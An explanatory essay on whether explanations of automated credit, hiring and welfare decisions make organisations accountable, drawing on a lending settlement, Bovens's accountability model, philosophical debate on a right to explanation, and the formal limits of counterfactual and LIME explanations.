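# Explaining automated decisions as a way to hold people and organisations accountable

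## Automated decisions, explanations and accountability

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes while relying heavily on the software's output. Lenders make such decisions about credit, employers about job applications, and public authorities about care and benefits. British data protection law uses the term only for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and in which no human takes a meaningful part, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator.

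The models behind automated decisions are often too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining why a system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Laws and ethics codes often assume, plausibly, that an organisation answers for a decision by explaining it, but this conflates several things that don't always occur together in practice.

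### One refused loan

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that uses scoring models to make and refinance student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the legal agreement that contains the terms, one model used the cohort default rate, the average rate of loan defaults at an applicant's college, until September 2017, and this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denies the allegations.

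When Earnest employees declined an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked educational variables that the scoring models used, and an employee who could not find the real reason picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When it produced no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application, with no insight into how that model worked.

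In the process the Attorney General alleged, a hypothetical applicant would receive a lower score because her college has a high default rate. The menu of reasons has no entry for colleges, so her adverse action notice, the statement of principal reasons that a US creditor must give a person it refuses, would cite "insufficient income". This would suggest that she needs to earn more, but to challenge the refusal she would need the true reason, the data the lender held about her, and a way to reach someone with the authority to reconsider it.

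The lender's staff need to know which version of the model scored the applicant, what data it used, and whether an underwriter overrode the result. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price, and the company had no process for recording their reasons. A regulator could do little with one applicant's file. It needs approval rates and loan terms for all applicants, broken down by group, and it needs to know who chose the college variable and whether anyone tested its effects. According to the Attorney General, Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact.

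### Accountability as a relation

People use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union, the public administration professor Mark Bovens likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition, which researchers on algorithms have since borrowed widely. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

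The relation usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, what procedure it followed and what resulted, and after a failure it normally also has to explain and justify its conduct. The two then debate, and the forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement on the actor's conduct.

Bovens includes consequences in the definition of accountability, though some scholars would leave them out. He does so because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from giving information voluntarily. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain reparation for people.

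An explanation of an automated decision is only part of the informing stage. Bovens's actor has to account for its *conduct*. A statement of which inputs lowered an applicant's score describes the behaviour of a model, but the lender has to account for including the college variable and failing to check its effect. The organisation giving the explanation also controls what it contains. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes information that an operator selects and "pushes" to an audience from information that an outsider can "pull" out to review the system. Earnest's applicants received what the menu allowed, while the Attorney General's investigators obtained internal chat messages in which underwriters worried about misapplied adjustments.

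Later writing on AI mostly follows Bovens here. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that his followers consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of large language models, counts disclosure and justification as one of five components. Explanations of single cases may not even be necessary. The allegation about the college variable, for example, rests on the contents of the scoring model and on outcomes across groups, and a regulator can establish both without explaining why any one person was refused.

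### Three levels, three kinds of forum

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations should support accountability at interpersonal, organisational and systemic levels. Applying Bovens's model to these levels gives each one its own forum.

| Level | Forum | Its question | Its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The decision subject (the person the decision is about), and whoever hears her appeal | Was this decision about me wrong? | She can appeal; the reviewer can reverse the decision |
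| Organisation | Managers, compliance officers, internal auditors | How did this decision come about, and did we follow our own rules? | Correct the data, reverse the decision, change or withdraw the model, discipline staff |
| Society | Regulators, courts, press, legislature | Is this system lawful and acceptable for everyone it affects? | Fines, orders and compensation; publicity; new law |

The decision subject is the weakest of these forums because she can ask about a decision, but someone else has to review and reverse it. For this reason, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) argue in *Conceptualising Contestability* that contesting a decision requires a channel for complaints and a process for reviewing them, as well as an explanation.

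An organisation is the actor when outsiders question it and the forum when it questions its own staff. An internal forum may exist only on paper. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new underwriting criterion met the fair lending policy, but according to the Attorney General the officer never received one. An internal forum also depends on traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a decision was made and who contributed to it. The settlement requires Earnest to document its algorithmic underwriting decisions and keep the documentation for four years. Earnest must also hold data on each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how staff used that prediction.

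At the level of society, an actor answers to different forums, which want different information and judge by different standards. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors ask for can conflict with the simplicity end users want. Forums face the problem of many hands, because outsiders can rarely tell who in an organisation contributed what. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a body, hold the person at the top or any one member responsible, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens finds the last option the most just, but courts and regulators often choose the first because they then don't have to search for the individuals responsible.

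Different companies may contribute to a decision made with software. Workday, a provider (the company that supplies a system), was sued over discrimination by its applicant-screening tools. It argued that the deployers, the employers who used the tools, made the hiring decisions. The court rejected the argument, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*.

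Their study applies Bovens's model to 43 real disputes over AI. In one, a copyright suit against the AI company Anthropic ended in compensation. In another, Clearview AI, a US face-recognition company, has largely avoided paying fines from several European data protection authorities by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction. Both disputes involved well-documented harm and organised challengers, and the researchers attribute the different outcomes to whether the forum could enforce its judgement. Because they selected disputes that had left a public trail, their study cannot show how often challenges succeed in general.

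### Kinds of explanation

A lender could give several truthful explanations for refusing our applicant. An explanation can be local, covering one case, or global, covering the system as a whole.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "We would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." An algorithm typically finds one by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's file that would reverse the decision. The algorithm needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the lender doesn't have to disclose how the model works. However, many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal. A lower default rate at the applicant's college, for example, might also have led to approval. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss the risk of "explanation hacking",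 in which the decision maker sends only the counterfactuals that suit it.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it influenced the result. An applicant might be told, "Your college's default rate lowered your score by 14 points, and your income raised it by 6." The two most common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the applicant's file and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, usually the average score, among the inputs. Both methods describe the model's behaviour and don't show whether it should use a given input.

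Some models, such as scorecards and fixed rules, are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard, a list of variables and weights that people had chosen by hand. The lender might tell an applicant, "You scored 10 points for your degree, 30 for income and 5 for your college, and approval requires 50." If the lender really used the scorecard it shows, there is little doubt that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model did.

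A global description explains how the model behaves across everyone, for example "Income and college default rate influence scores most, and the model is less accurate for applicants under 25." Developers often publish such information in a model card, a short document on a model's performance and design choices. Dhar and colleagues consider global methods most useful to developers and auditors, and local methods most useful to decision subjects and the staff who deal with them.

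The last kind concerns people and procedures: "An outside firm built the model, our credit committee approved it, and the lending review team can reconsider your case." The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, included it in joint guidance. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Each can concern the outcome of one decision or the process of building and running the system. The responsibility explanation covers who is accountable at each stage and whom to ask for a human review, which brings it closer to Bovens's idea of conduct than any account of the model's inputs. (A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the UK's culture department, DCMS, announced in *Information Commission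 succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).)

Any of these explanations can be presented to the applicant in fluent prose. Dhar and colleagues warn that generated text may contain invented or selectively chosen reasons and omit uncertainty, and that its fluency can undermine accountability when an organisation uses it to defend a refusal.

### Explaining, justifying, contesting, repairing

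A justification is an argument that a decision, or the use of a system, is right by some standard. An explanation can be true without justifying the decision. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card. "You do not hold a green card" would have been an accurate and complete explanation of such a refusal, but the Attorney General objected to the rule itself because she thought it risked discrimination by national origin.

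The ICO and the Turing Institute do not clearly separate explaining a decision from justifying it. They say the primary aim of explaining is "justifying a particular result" to the person affected, and they count a demonstration that the organisation acted responsibly as part of the explanation. A lender's defence of its own conduct then falls under the same heading as the reasons for its decision. Huang and Grote separate the two firmly and reserve "justification" for the use of a model as a whole. On their account, the developers and the deciding organisation must show that the model is reliable, which is work for experts, but a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself.

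Contestability is a refused loan applicant's ability to challenge the decision as wrong and have it reviewed and reversed. Recourse is her ability to get a different decision in future by changing something about her situation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by their assumptions. Recourse assumes the lender was right that she would not have repaid, so she must become someone who would. When she contests the decision, she claims that the lender was wrong and that she would have repaid.

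Advising an applicant for the future and giving her grounds for a challenge also require different information. Advice has to name things she can change, such as her savings. Grounds for a challenge often lie in things she cannot change, such as race or age, so Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes. They also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, LIME indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised her chance of approval. That looks absurd and suggests that the model errs somewhere among cases like hers, but it does not establish that her own refusal was an error.

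Redress is the correction of a wrong decision and the repair of the harm. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes it as correcting the error or securing the person's rights by other means. Lawyers use "recourse" for something close to redress. Lyons and colleagues point out that legal recourse means righting a wrong, for instance through compensation, while algorithmic recourse means telling the person what to change. Accountability does not guarantee redress. Earnest's $2.5 million went to the state, and the Attorney General may use it to pay consumers or put it into the general fund.

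### What each kind of evidence can test

Whether explanations help with any of this is partly a matter of argument and partly of fact. Philosophical and legal argument can establish what a decision subject is owed and why, but not what happens once they receive it. Formal analysis can prove what a given explanation implies about an error. Computer tests measure whether explanations match the model and whether the changes they recommend would change the decision. Statutes and court rulings determine who may demand an explanation but provide little evidence of who does so. Experiments can isolate how an explanation affects decision subjects, the staff who review decisions and the assignment of blame, but they usually involve invented cases and low stakes. Researchers inside organisations can observe how people trace a decision and divide responsibility, but only where the organisation lets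 them in. Records of requests, complaints and appeals show how people use their rights but leave out anyone who never complained. Audits and public registers test whether outsiders can examine a system at all. Inquiries and lawsuits can compel documents and testimony, so they are the most detailed source on responsibility and redress, but they cover only the failures that became known.

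## The philosophical and legal arguments for and against explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for a moral right to explanation, and many later critics respond to that paper. The argument draws on cases like IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had lost colleagues this way, asked how anyone could justify using a measure they could not explain to evaluate people.

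### The case for explanation

Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. It combines the abilities to have a say in an institution's rules, to plan one's life to meet them, and to hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody will show him the laws he must obey or name the charge he must rebut.

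Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on decision makers' discretion. A weighty interest justifies such a limit only if the interest is widespread and under real threat, and if the limit would protect it better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden. She finds the interest weighty enough in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These include private institutions if they distribute goods that matter to justice, such as credit.

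She would require a lender to state the rule it applies and its main reasons for the rule, and to describe what generally leads borrowers to repay, so that the applicant knows what to work on. This is a global explanation combined with a justification. It is less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests, because the lender would not have to reconstruct how its model reached one applicant's score.

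Lawyers often base the case for explanation on the right to challenge a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and Huang and Grote note that some legal scholars derive a right to explanation from it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. This right would supplement rules that govern whole systems in advance. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025), Metikoš and van Domselaar also use the values of contestation to argue for explanation rights in courts that use AI.

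Lazar (2022) thinks the powerful owe explanations to their whole political community. Automated systems intensify some people's power over others, and such power is legitimate only if members of the community can determine that its holders use it properly. Lazar calls this a publicity requirement and argues that the powerful can meet it only by explaining their decisions. On this view, a citizen who never applied for a loan may still have a claim to know how lenders decide. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, instead appeal to informed consent and trust to justify a right to an explanation after the fact.

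In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues observed that the law tends to require people to explain a decision when it affects someone else, when it would be useful to know that the decision was wrong, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. They recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard for the time being.

These writers disagree about who may ask for an explanation and what it should contain, but their arguments have a common core:

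1. A person can challenge a decision only if she understands it.
2. An explanation gives her that understanding.
3. A forum, such as an appeals officer or a court, will act on her challenge.

If all of this is true, an organisation becomes answerable for its decisions by explaining them. To argue for a right to explanation, defenders of this view must also show that the burden of explaining is tolerable.

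### Can people challenge what they do not understand?

Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. None explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. With the score as the only evidence, his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that using the tests was discriminatory.

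Vredenburgh discusses Behm's case because it seems to count against her argument. She replies that most people in his position, without a lawyer for a father, would not have realised that a test score gave them grounds for complaint. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is also unlikely to know that employers use credit scores as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the proxy is doubtful. She needs to know the employer's reasons before she can challenge them. This reply is only partly convincing. Someone had to understand what Behm's score meant, but that person was his father, so the case supports giving people lawyers at least as strongly as giving them explanations.

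A person can help correct some errors without understanding the decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. An explanation of the refusal might not mention the ratio, so the bank would find the mistake more reliably by asking Aisha to confirm that its data about her are correct.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes rather than by explanations. She argues that if a system consistently favours the rich, this is reason enough to act, whether or not anyone can explain why. The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify a bias, and that developers can correct the bias without explaining the model (as summarised by Buijsman, 2026, in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons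 to Require AI Explainability*).

Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve a person's control over her own life. A loan applicant could not learn from statistics on thousands of loans whether the lender misjudged her. Huang and Grote object that outcome-based proposals leave the individual with nothing to do on her own behalf. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation.

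### A model's logic and an organisation's reasons

Even a clear account of a model may leave its user unable to judge the decision. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish a model that is too complex to follow from one that people can follow but whose patterns make no intuitive sense to them. Explaining a model's logic helps with the complexity but does not show that the logic is justified.

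In Taylor's example, a mortgage applicant learns that the bank refused her because she lacked a long loan history. The explanation is true, but she cannot tell from it why loan history is useful to the model. A long history may be evidence that a person handles credit responsibly, or it may be useful only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair and could entrench inequality.

Selbst and Barocas want to know why developers built the model as they did, and recommend that developers document their choices. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, go further and argue that justification should guide the governance of algorithms. Who has to justify what, and to whom, should then determine the form an explanation takes.

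Vredenburgh can accept most of this, since she already requires the decision maker to give reasons for its rule. But Taylor doubts that there are always reasons to give. She compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. The organisation behind the system does have reasons but often keeps them secret.

The objection is strong against anyone who expects to find reasons inside a model, but weaker against accountability in Bovens's sense, because people at Earnest chose the college variable and a regulator can ask them why. If a lender lets a learning algorithm choose among thousands of variables, the lender's only reason for using a particular one may be that it improves the predictions, but the lender can still state and defend that reason.

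*An Uninterpretable Right* raises a related legal worry. It describes the explanation rights in the GDPR and the EU's AI Act as reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) replies that an algorithm's complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation. Taylor thinks it is an open empirical question whether anyone can reliably identify the factors that made a difference to a complex model's decision. A lender could avoid the problem by using a model as simple as Earnest's scorecard.

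### What a lay person can use

Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argue in *A Minimalist Account of the Right to Explanation* (2025) that even an applicant who receives a faithful explanation may be unable to interpret it correctly, because doing so takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which few lay people have.

Huang and Grote illustrate the difficulty through the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the explanation he receives, the model would not have classified him this way if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. To see that the pattern does not apply to him, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia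 and thalassaemia, and combine these facts.

Vredenburgh responds by proposing free experts and advocates. She cites a pilot programme in Indiana that automated welfare eligibility decisions. Applicants received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An adviser who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could detect, such as employers systematically rejecting a particular group of people.

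Huang and Grote combine such advisers with a different way of giving explanations, in which the applicant questions the model herself. She could ask, for example, whether it would have approved her if she were five years younger or had scored higher on a particular test. This would let her test her own suspicions and depend less on what the organisation chose to tell her. The number of questions would have to be limited, because answers to enough of them could reveal the model itself or sensitive information about other people. Huang and Grote accept that all this raises the cost, but leave open how much is acceptable.

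Vredenburgh also argues that people often need only a general description of how a system works. Australia's automated system for detecting welfare debts assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year, so it attributed too much income to seasonal workers in the fortnights when they earned little. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning how the system had processed their own case. But this flaw was a single assumption that anyone could understand. A flaw in a model with thousands of interacting variables is harder to publicise, and Vredenburgh concedes that simple descriptions of very complex systems will be somewhat inaccurate.

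Grote and Paulo would rather protect people the way medicine does. Patients seldom assess the evidence for a drug themselves, because independent institutions have established its safety. A similar institution for automated decisions would relieve the applicant of a task she cannot perform, but she would also lose her part in checking the decision.

### Seeing and controlling

Someone who understands a decision and can show that it is wrong still needs a forum that will act. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system can govern it. Disclosure changes little if the organisation has nothing to fear from the people it informs. In *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (2024), Stamboliev similarly rejects the idea that explainable AI is enough to empower citizens, and objects to treating transparency as a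 technical matter outside politics.

Defenders of explanation mostly agree with this critique. Vredenburgh writes that a person cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process. She adds that an appeals process is just as useless to people who do not know whether they should appeal. She treats explanation as one of several rights that depend on each other. On this view, the law must ensure that a forum will act instead of assuming that it will, and the critique applies fully to any organisation that offers explanations but no appeal.

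Kaminski and Urban ask what would make a right to contest automated decisions effective. A law can spell out the steps of a challenge, or it can set a general standard and leave the organisation to design the procedure. It can also guarantee only that someone will hear the challenge, or specify the grounds on which the challenger is entitled to win. Even a perfect explanation would help an applicant much more under some of these laws than under others.

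Huang and Grote point out that an organisation may lose trust or face liability if a challenge to its decision succeeds, so it may have an incentive to hide its errors. The same organisation may both write the explanation and hear the appeal.

### Double standards

Even a helpful explanation may be too burdensome to provide, and critics argue that defenders of explanation demand more from machines than from people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues note that nobody expects to inspect the brain of a judge or an official. People accept the reasons a human gives, although humans often understand their own thinking poorly. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithms should be pitched at the same level as the reasons people give.

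Karlan and Kugelberg find no good reason to require more justification for automated decisions than for other areas of social and scientific policy. Taylor thinks that a right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. She does not consider this objection decisive, but it means that the case for the right must be very strong. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex London argues that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they worked, and that requiring explainable systems could harm patients if those systems are less accurate. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) rejects the argument that medical AI must be explainable to be legitimate.

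Vredenburgh avoids part of this objection because her proposed right to explanation also covers human bureaucracies. She points out that the law already requires people to give reasons. British guidance on workplace discipline requires clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action, and a US agency that proposes a new rule has to explain why it is needed. She infers that giving explanations is a tolerable burden. This inference is weak because a legal duty to give reasons does not show how well anyone carries it out. Earnest's menu, for example, made it easy to give reasons, but some of those reasons were wrong.

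She also thinks the duty to explain depends on the stakes, with no right to explanation for trivial decisions. When an institution distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. For important benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough. US law already draws a similar distinction. A lender must give reasons for every refusal of credit, whereas an employer must justify its hiring practices once there is evidence of discrimination, such as hiring members of a protected group at no more than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

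Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, ask whether language models could make explanations cheaper. They describe a consensus that people have a moral right to an explanation of high-stakes automated decisions, but Karlan and Kugelberg denied that such a right exists in a paper from the same year.

Buijsman replies to those who think accuracy is enough. In high-stakes settings a human usually makes the final decision, and people often follow a system when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, so an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. He argues that it matters whether someone can explain the decision, which may be possible even if nobody can explain the model. For example, a loan officer could use an opaque system to flag missing documents and then decide on grounds she can state herself. Buijsman would avoid systems that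 largely make the decision and leave a human to check the output. His approach answers much of the charge of a double standard, since it asks the loan officer only for the kind of reasons people already give. It would also rule out much of the automation that lenders and employers want.

### Proof in place of disclosure

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposed a form of accountability that does not depend on explanation. They wanted organisations to prove that they had fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone, a property they called procedural regularity. Cryptography makes it possible to do this without revealing the rule. For a lender, the procedure might work as follows:

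1. Before it decides any cases, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its rule. This is a string of characters, computed from the rule, that works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders cannot read the rule from it, and the lender cannot later substitute another rule.
2. For each applicant, the lender makes a similar commitment to the data it used.
3. With each decision, it issues a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a mathematical proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, produces this result, and it discloses nothing else about the rule.
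4. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof. If a court later orders the lender to reveal the rule, the court can confirm that it matches the commitment.

Kroll and colleagues also argued, in a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, that publishing a system's code is "often neither necessary" nor sufficient to demonstrate that a process is fair. Other techniques can reveal how a system behaves, and the code may be too difficult to analyse.

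Zero-knowledge proofs would have exposed the unrecorded overrides at Earnest, because a decision that departed from the sealed rule would have had no valid proof. However, Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants without a green card would have passed, because a lender can apply an objectionable rule consistently. The same techniques can prove that a hidden rule has other properties, such as never using a particular variable, but someone has to decide which properties to require.

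Procedural regularity therefore supports traceability better than contestability. Our loan applicant would know that the lender had applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, but not what the rule was, so she could not criticise it or work out how to satisfy it. Similarly, Lazar's citizens could confirm that the lender used its power consistently, but not that it used it legitimately.

### Questions of fact

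Much of this disagreement depends on factual assumptions. Karlan and Kugelberg accept exceptions where an explanation is the only way to catch an unjustified decision, so their case depends on such situations being rare. Vredenburgh has to assume that people can find mistakes using a general description and an adviser, and that institutions can afford to provide both. Grote and Paulo's pessimism depends on how badly lay people misread explanations, and Taylor's on whether faithful explanations of complex models are available. Her alternative requires that studies of outcomes detect the harms that matter, including harms to people who belong to no obvious group.

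It is also uncertain how often people who receive an explanation go on to complain, and how often a reviewer then reverses the decision. Answering these questions requires evidence as well as argument.

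## Formal analysis: what an explanation can show about a wrong decision

Mathematics can settle part of this disagreement without data on how people behave. Suppose an explanation is faithful to the model (which computer tests can check), the applicant reads it correctly, and a reviewer is ready to listen. Formal analysis can then show whether the explanation gives the reviewer a reason to reverse the decision.

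### An invented loan

In the usual formal setting, a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.80 and the model's estimate for one applicant is 0.76, so the lender refuses her. She earns 36,000 a year, but her file lists 30,000, and she does not know what the file contains. If the file had listed 34,000, with everything else in it unchanged, the lender would have approved the loan.

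The threshold reflects how the lender weighs two kinds of mistake. Among applicants with a probability of exactly 0.80, four out of five would repay. A lender that sets the threshold there treats one default as being as bad as refusing four people who would have repaid.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactuals to help them understand a decision, contest it or obtain a different one next time, and the EU's Court of Justice has since endorsed information of this kind. They find a counterfactual by solving

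$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x_i,x')$$

$x_i$ is the applicant's file and $x'$ is an altered copy of it. The model $f$, whose weights $w$ stay fixed, gives the altered copy the score $f_w(x')$. The target $y'$ is a score that would lead to approval, say 0.81. The squared term measures how far the altered copy's score is from the target, and $d(x_i,x')$ measures how much the altered copy differs from the real file.

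The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two distances. With $\lambda$ at 1, leaving the applicant's file unchanged gives a total of only $(0.76-0.81)^2 = 0.0025$. Almost any useful change would give a larger total, so the search would barely alter the file. The algorithm therefore repeats the search with larger and larger values of $\lambda$ until the altered file scores close enough to the target.

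To compare a change in income with a change in, say, years at an address, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature usually varies:

$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values for feature $k$ and the median value. If it is 8,000 for income, an extra 4,000 of income adds 0.5 to the total distance. Adding up absolute changes, rather than their squares, favours counterfactuals that change only one or two features. When the researchers tried a plain squared distance on a model that predicted law students' grades, some counterfactuals had earlier grade averages of 8.4 and minus 1.6. With the weighted distance, the counterfactuals kept the earlier grades and changed the entrance test score.

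The distance treats features as independent. This is a poor model of how people improve their prospects, since someone who changes jobs to earn more will also have spent less time in her current job. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption as a sensible model of errors in the data, which people could find using counterfactuals.

In the invented loan, the search might produce "4,000 more would have been enough." This is true, but the applicant knows that she earns 36,000 and will conclude that she needs 40,000. If the lender instead writes that it refused her because her income was 30,000, she can see that the file is wrong. Telling her that she needed 34,000 would also reveal the error, because she already earns more than that. Wachter and colleagues include the recorded value in their template for a counterfactual, but they also give an example of advice for the future that states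 only the increase, 4,000 pounds a year.

Even the full statement helps only because it mentions income, which happens to be the wrong entry. An equally true statement about her savings would not have exposed the error. Wachter and colleagues point out that a person with no hint may have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual shortens that list to entries that mattered, but it may not mention the wrong one.

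### What makes a decision wrong

An applicant who calls a loan refusal "wrong" could mean several things, which Freiesleben and colleagues define separately. They start from the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay. Let $y=1$ if the applicant would repay and $y=0$ otherwise. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches $y$.

Nobody can observe $y$ in advance, so the lender relies on features $x$, such as income and savings. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that a person with these features repays, and $\tau$ the threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve if $p(x)>\tau$ and refuse otherwise. The lender does not know $p$ either. It has a model's estimate $\hat p$ and a file $\tilde x$ that may contain mistakes, and it approves if $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$.

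A decision is normatively contestable if it is normatively incorrect, and epistemically contestable if it is epistemically incorrect. If a lender refuses a loan to an applicant whose whole record suggests she won't repay, but she then wins the lottery and would have repaid, the refusal was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker levels, at which an error lies only somewhere among possible files that differ slightly from the applicant's.

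| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision does not match whether she would repay | Overruling evidence comes closest |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision does not match what her true features warrant | A wrong entry in her file; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly for some file close to hers | A counterfactual or Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
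| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for some file close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Most models err somewhere, so a lender can admit an error at either of the weaker levels and still stand by the refusal.

### Why explanations stop short

The applicant can use an explanation to find an error only by comparing it with her own intuitions about how credit decisions should work. Freiesleben and colleagues, who take this idea from Selbst and Barocas, examine three such intuitions and assume that each is correct.

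If, as seems intuitive, people with nearly identical files should receive the same decision, then a counterfactual shows that the model is wrong about one of two files, because it describes a file nearly identical to the applicant's that would receive the opposite decision. But the mistake may be in the counterfactual's decision rather than the applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a toy example in which each person has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. The model approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its estimate climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ rises to 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 when it should approve everyone above 0.5. The model refuses a person at 0.2 and would approve her counterfactual at 0.26. The approval is the mistake, and a lender that corrected it would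 refuse both.

LIME can reveal a conflict with another intuition, that more of something good, such as income, should never lower the estimate. In the toy example, LIME would correctly show a person at 0.6 that the estimate falls as $x$ rises. Her estimate is wrong, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but the model correctly approves everyone close to her. Even to reveal this conflict, LIME's simple formula must fit the model closely, with an average squared error smaller than the variance that the feature contributes to the formula. The result can also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues show a curve whose straight-line approximations at a single point slope up or down depending on how wide a range they cover.

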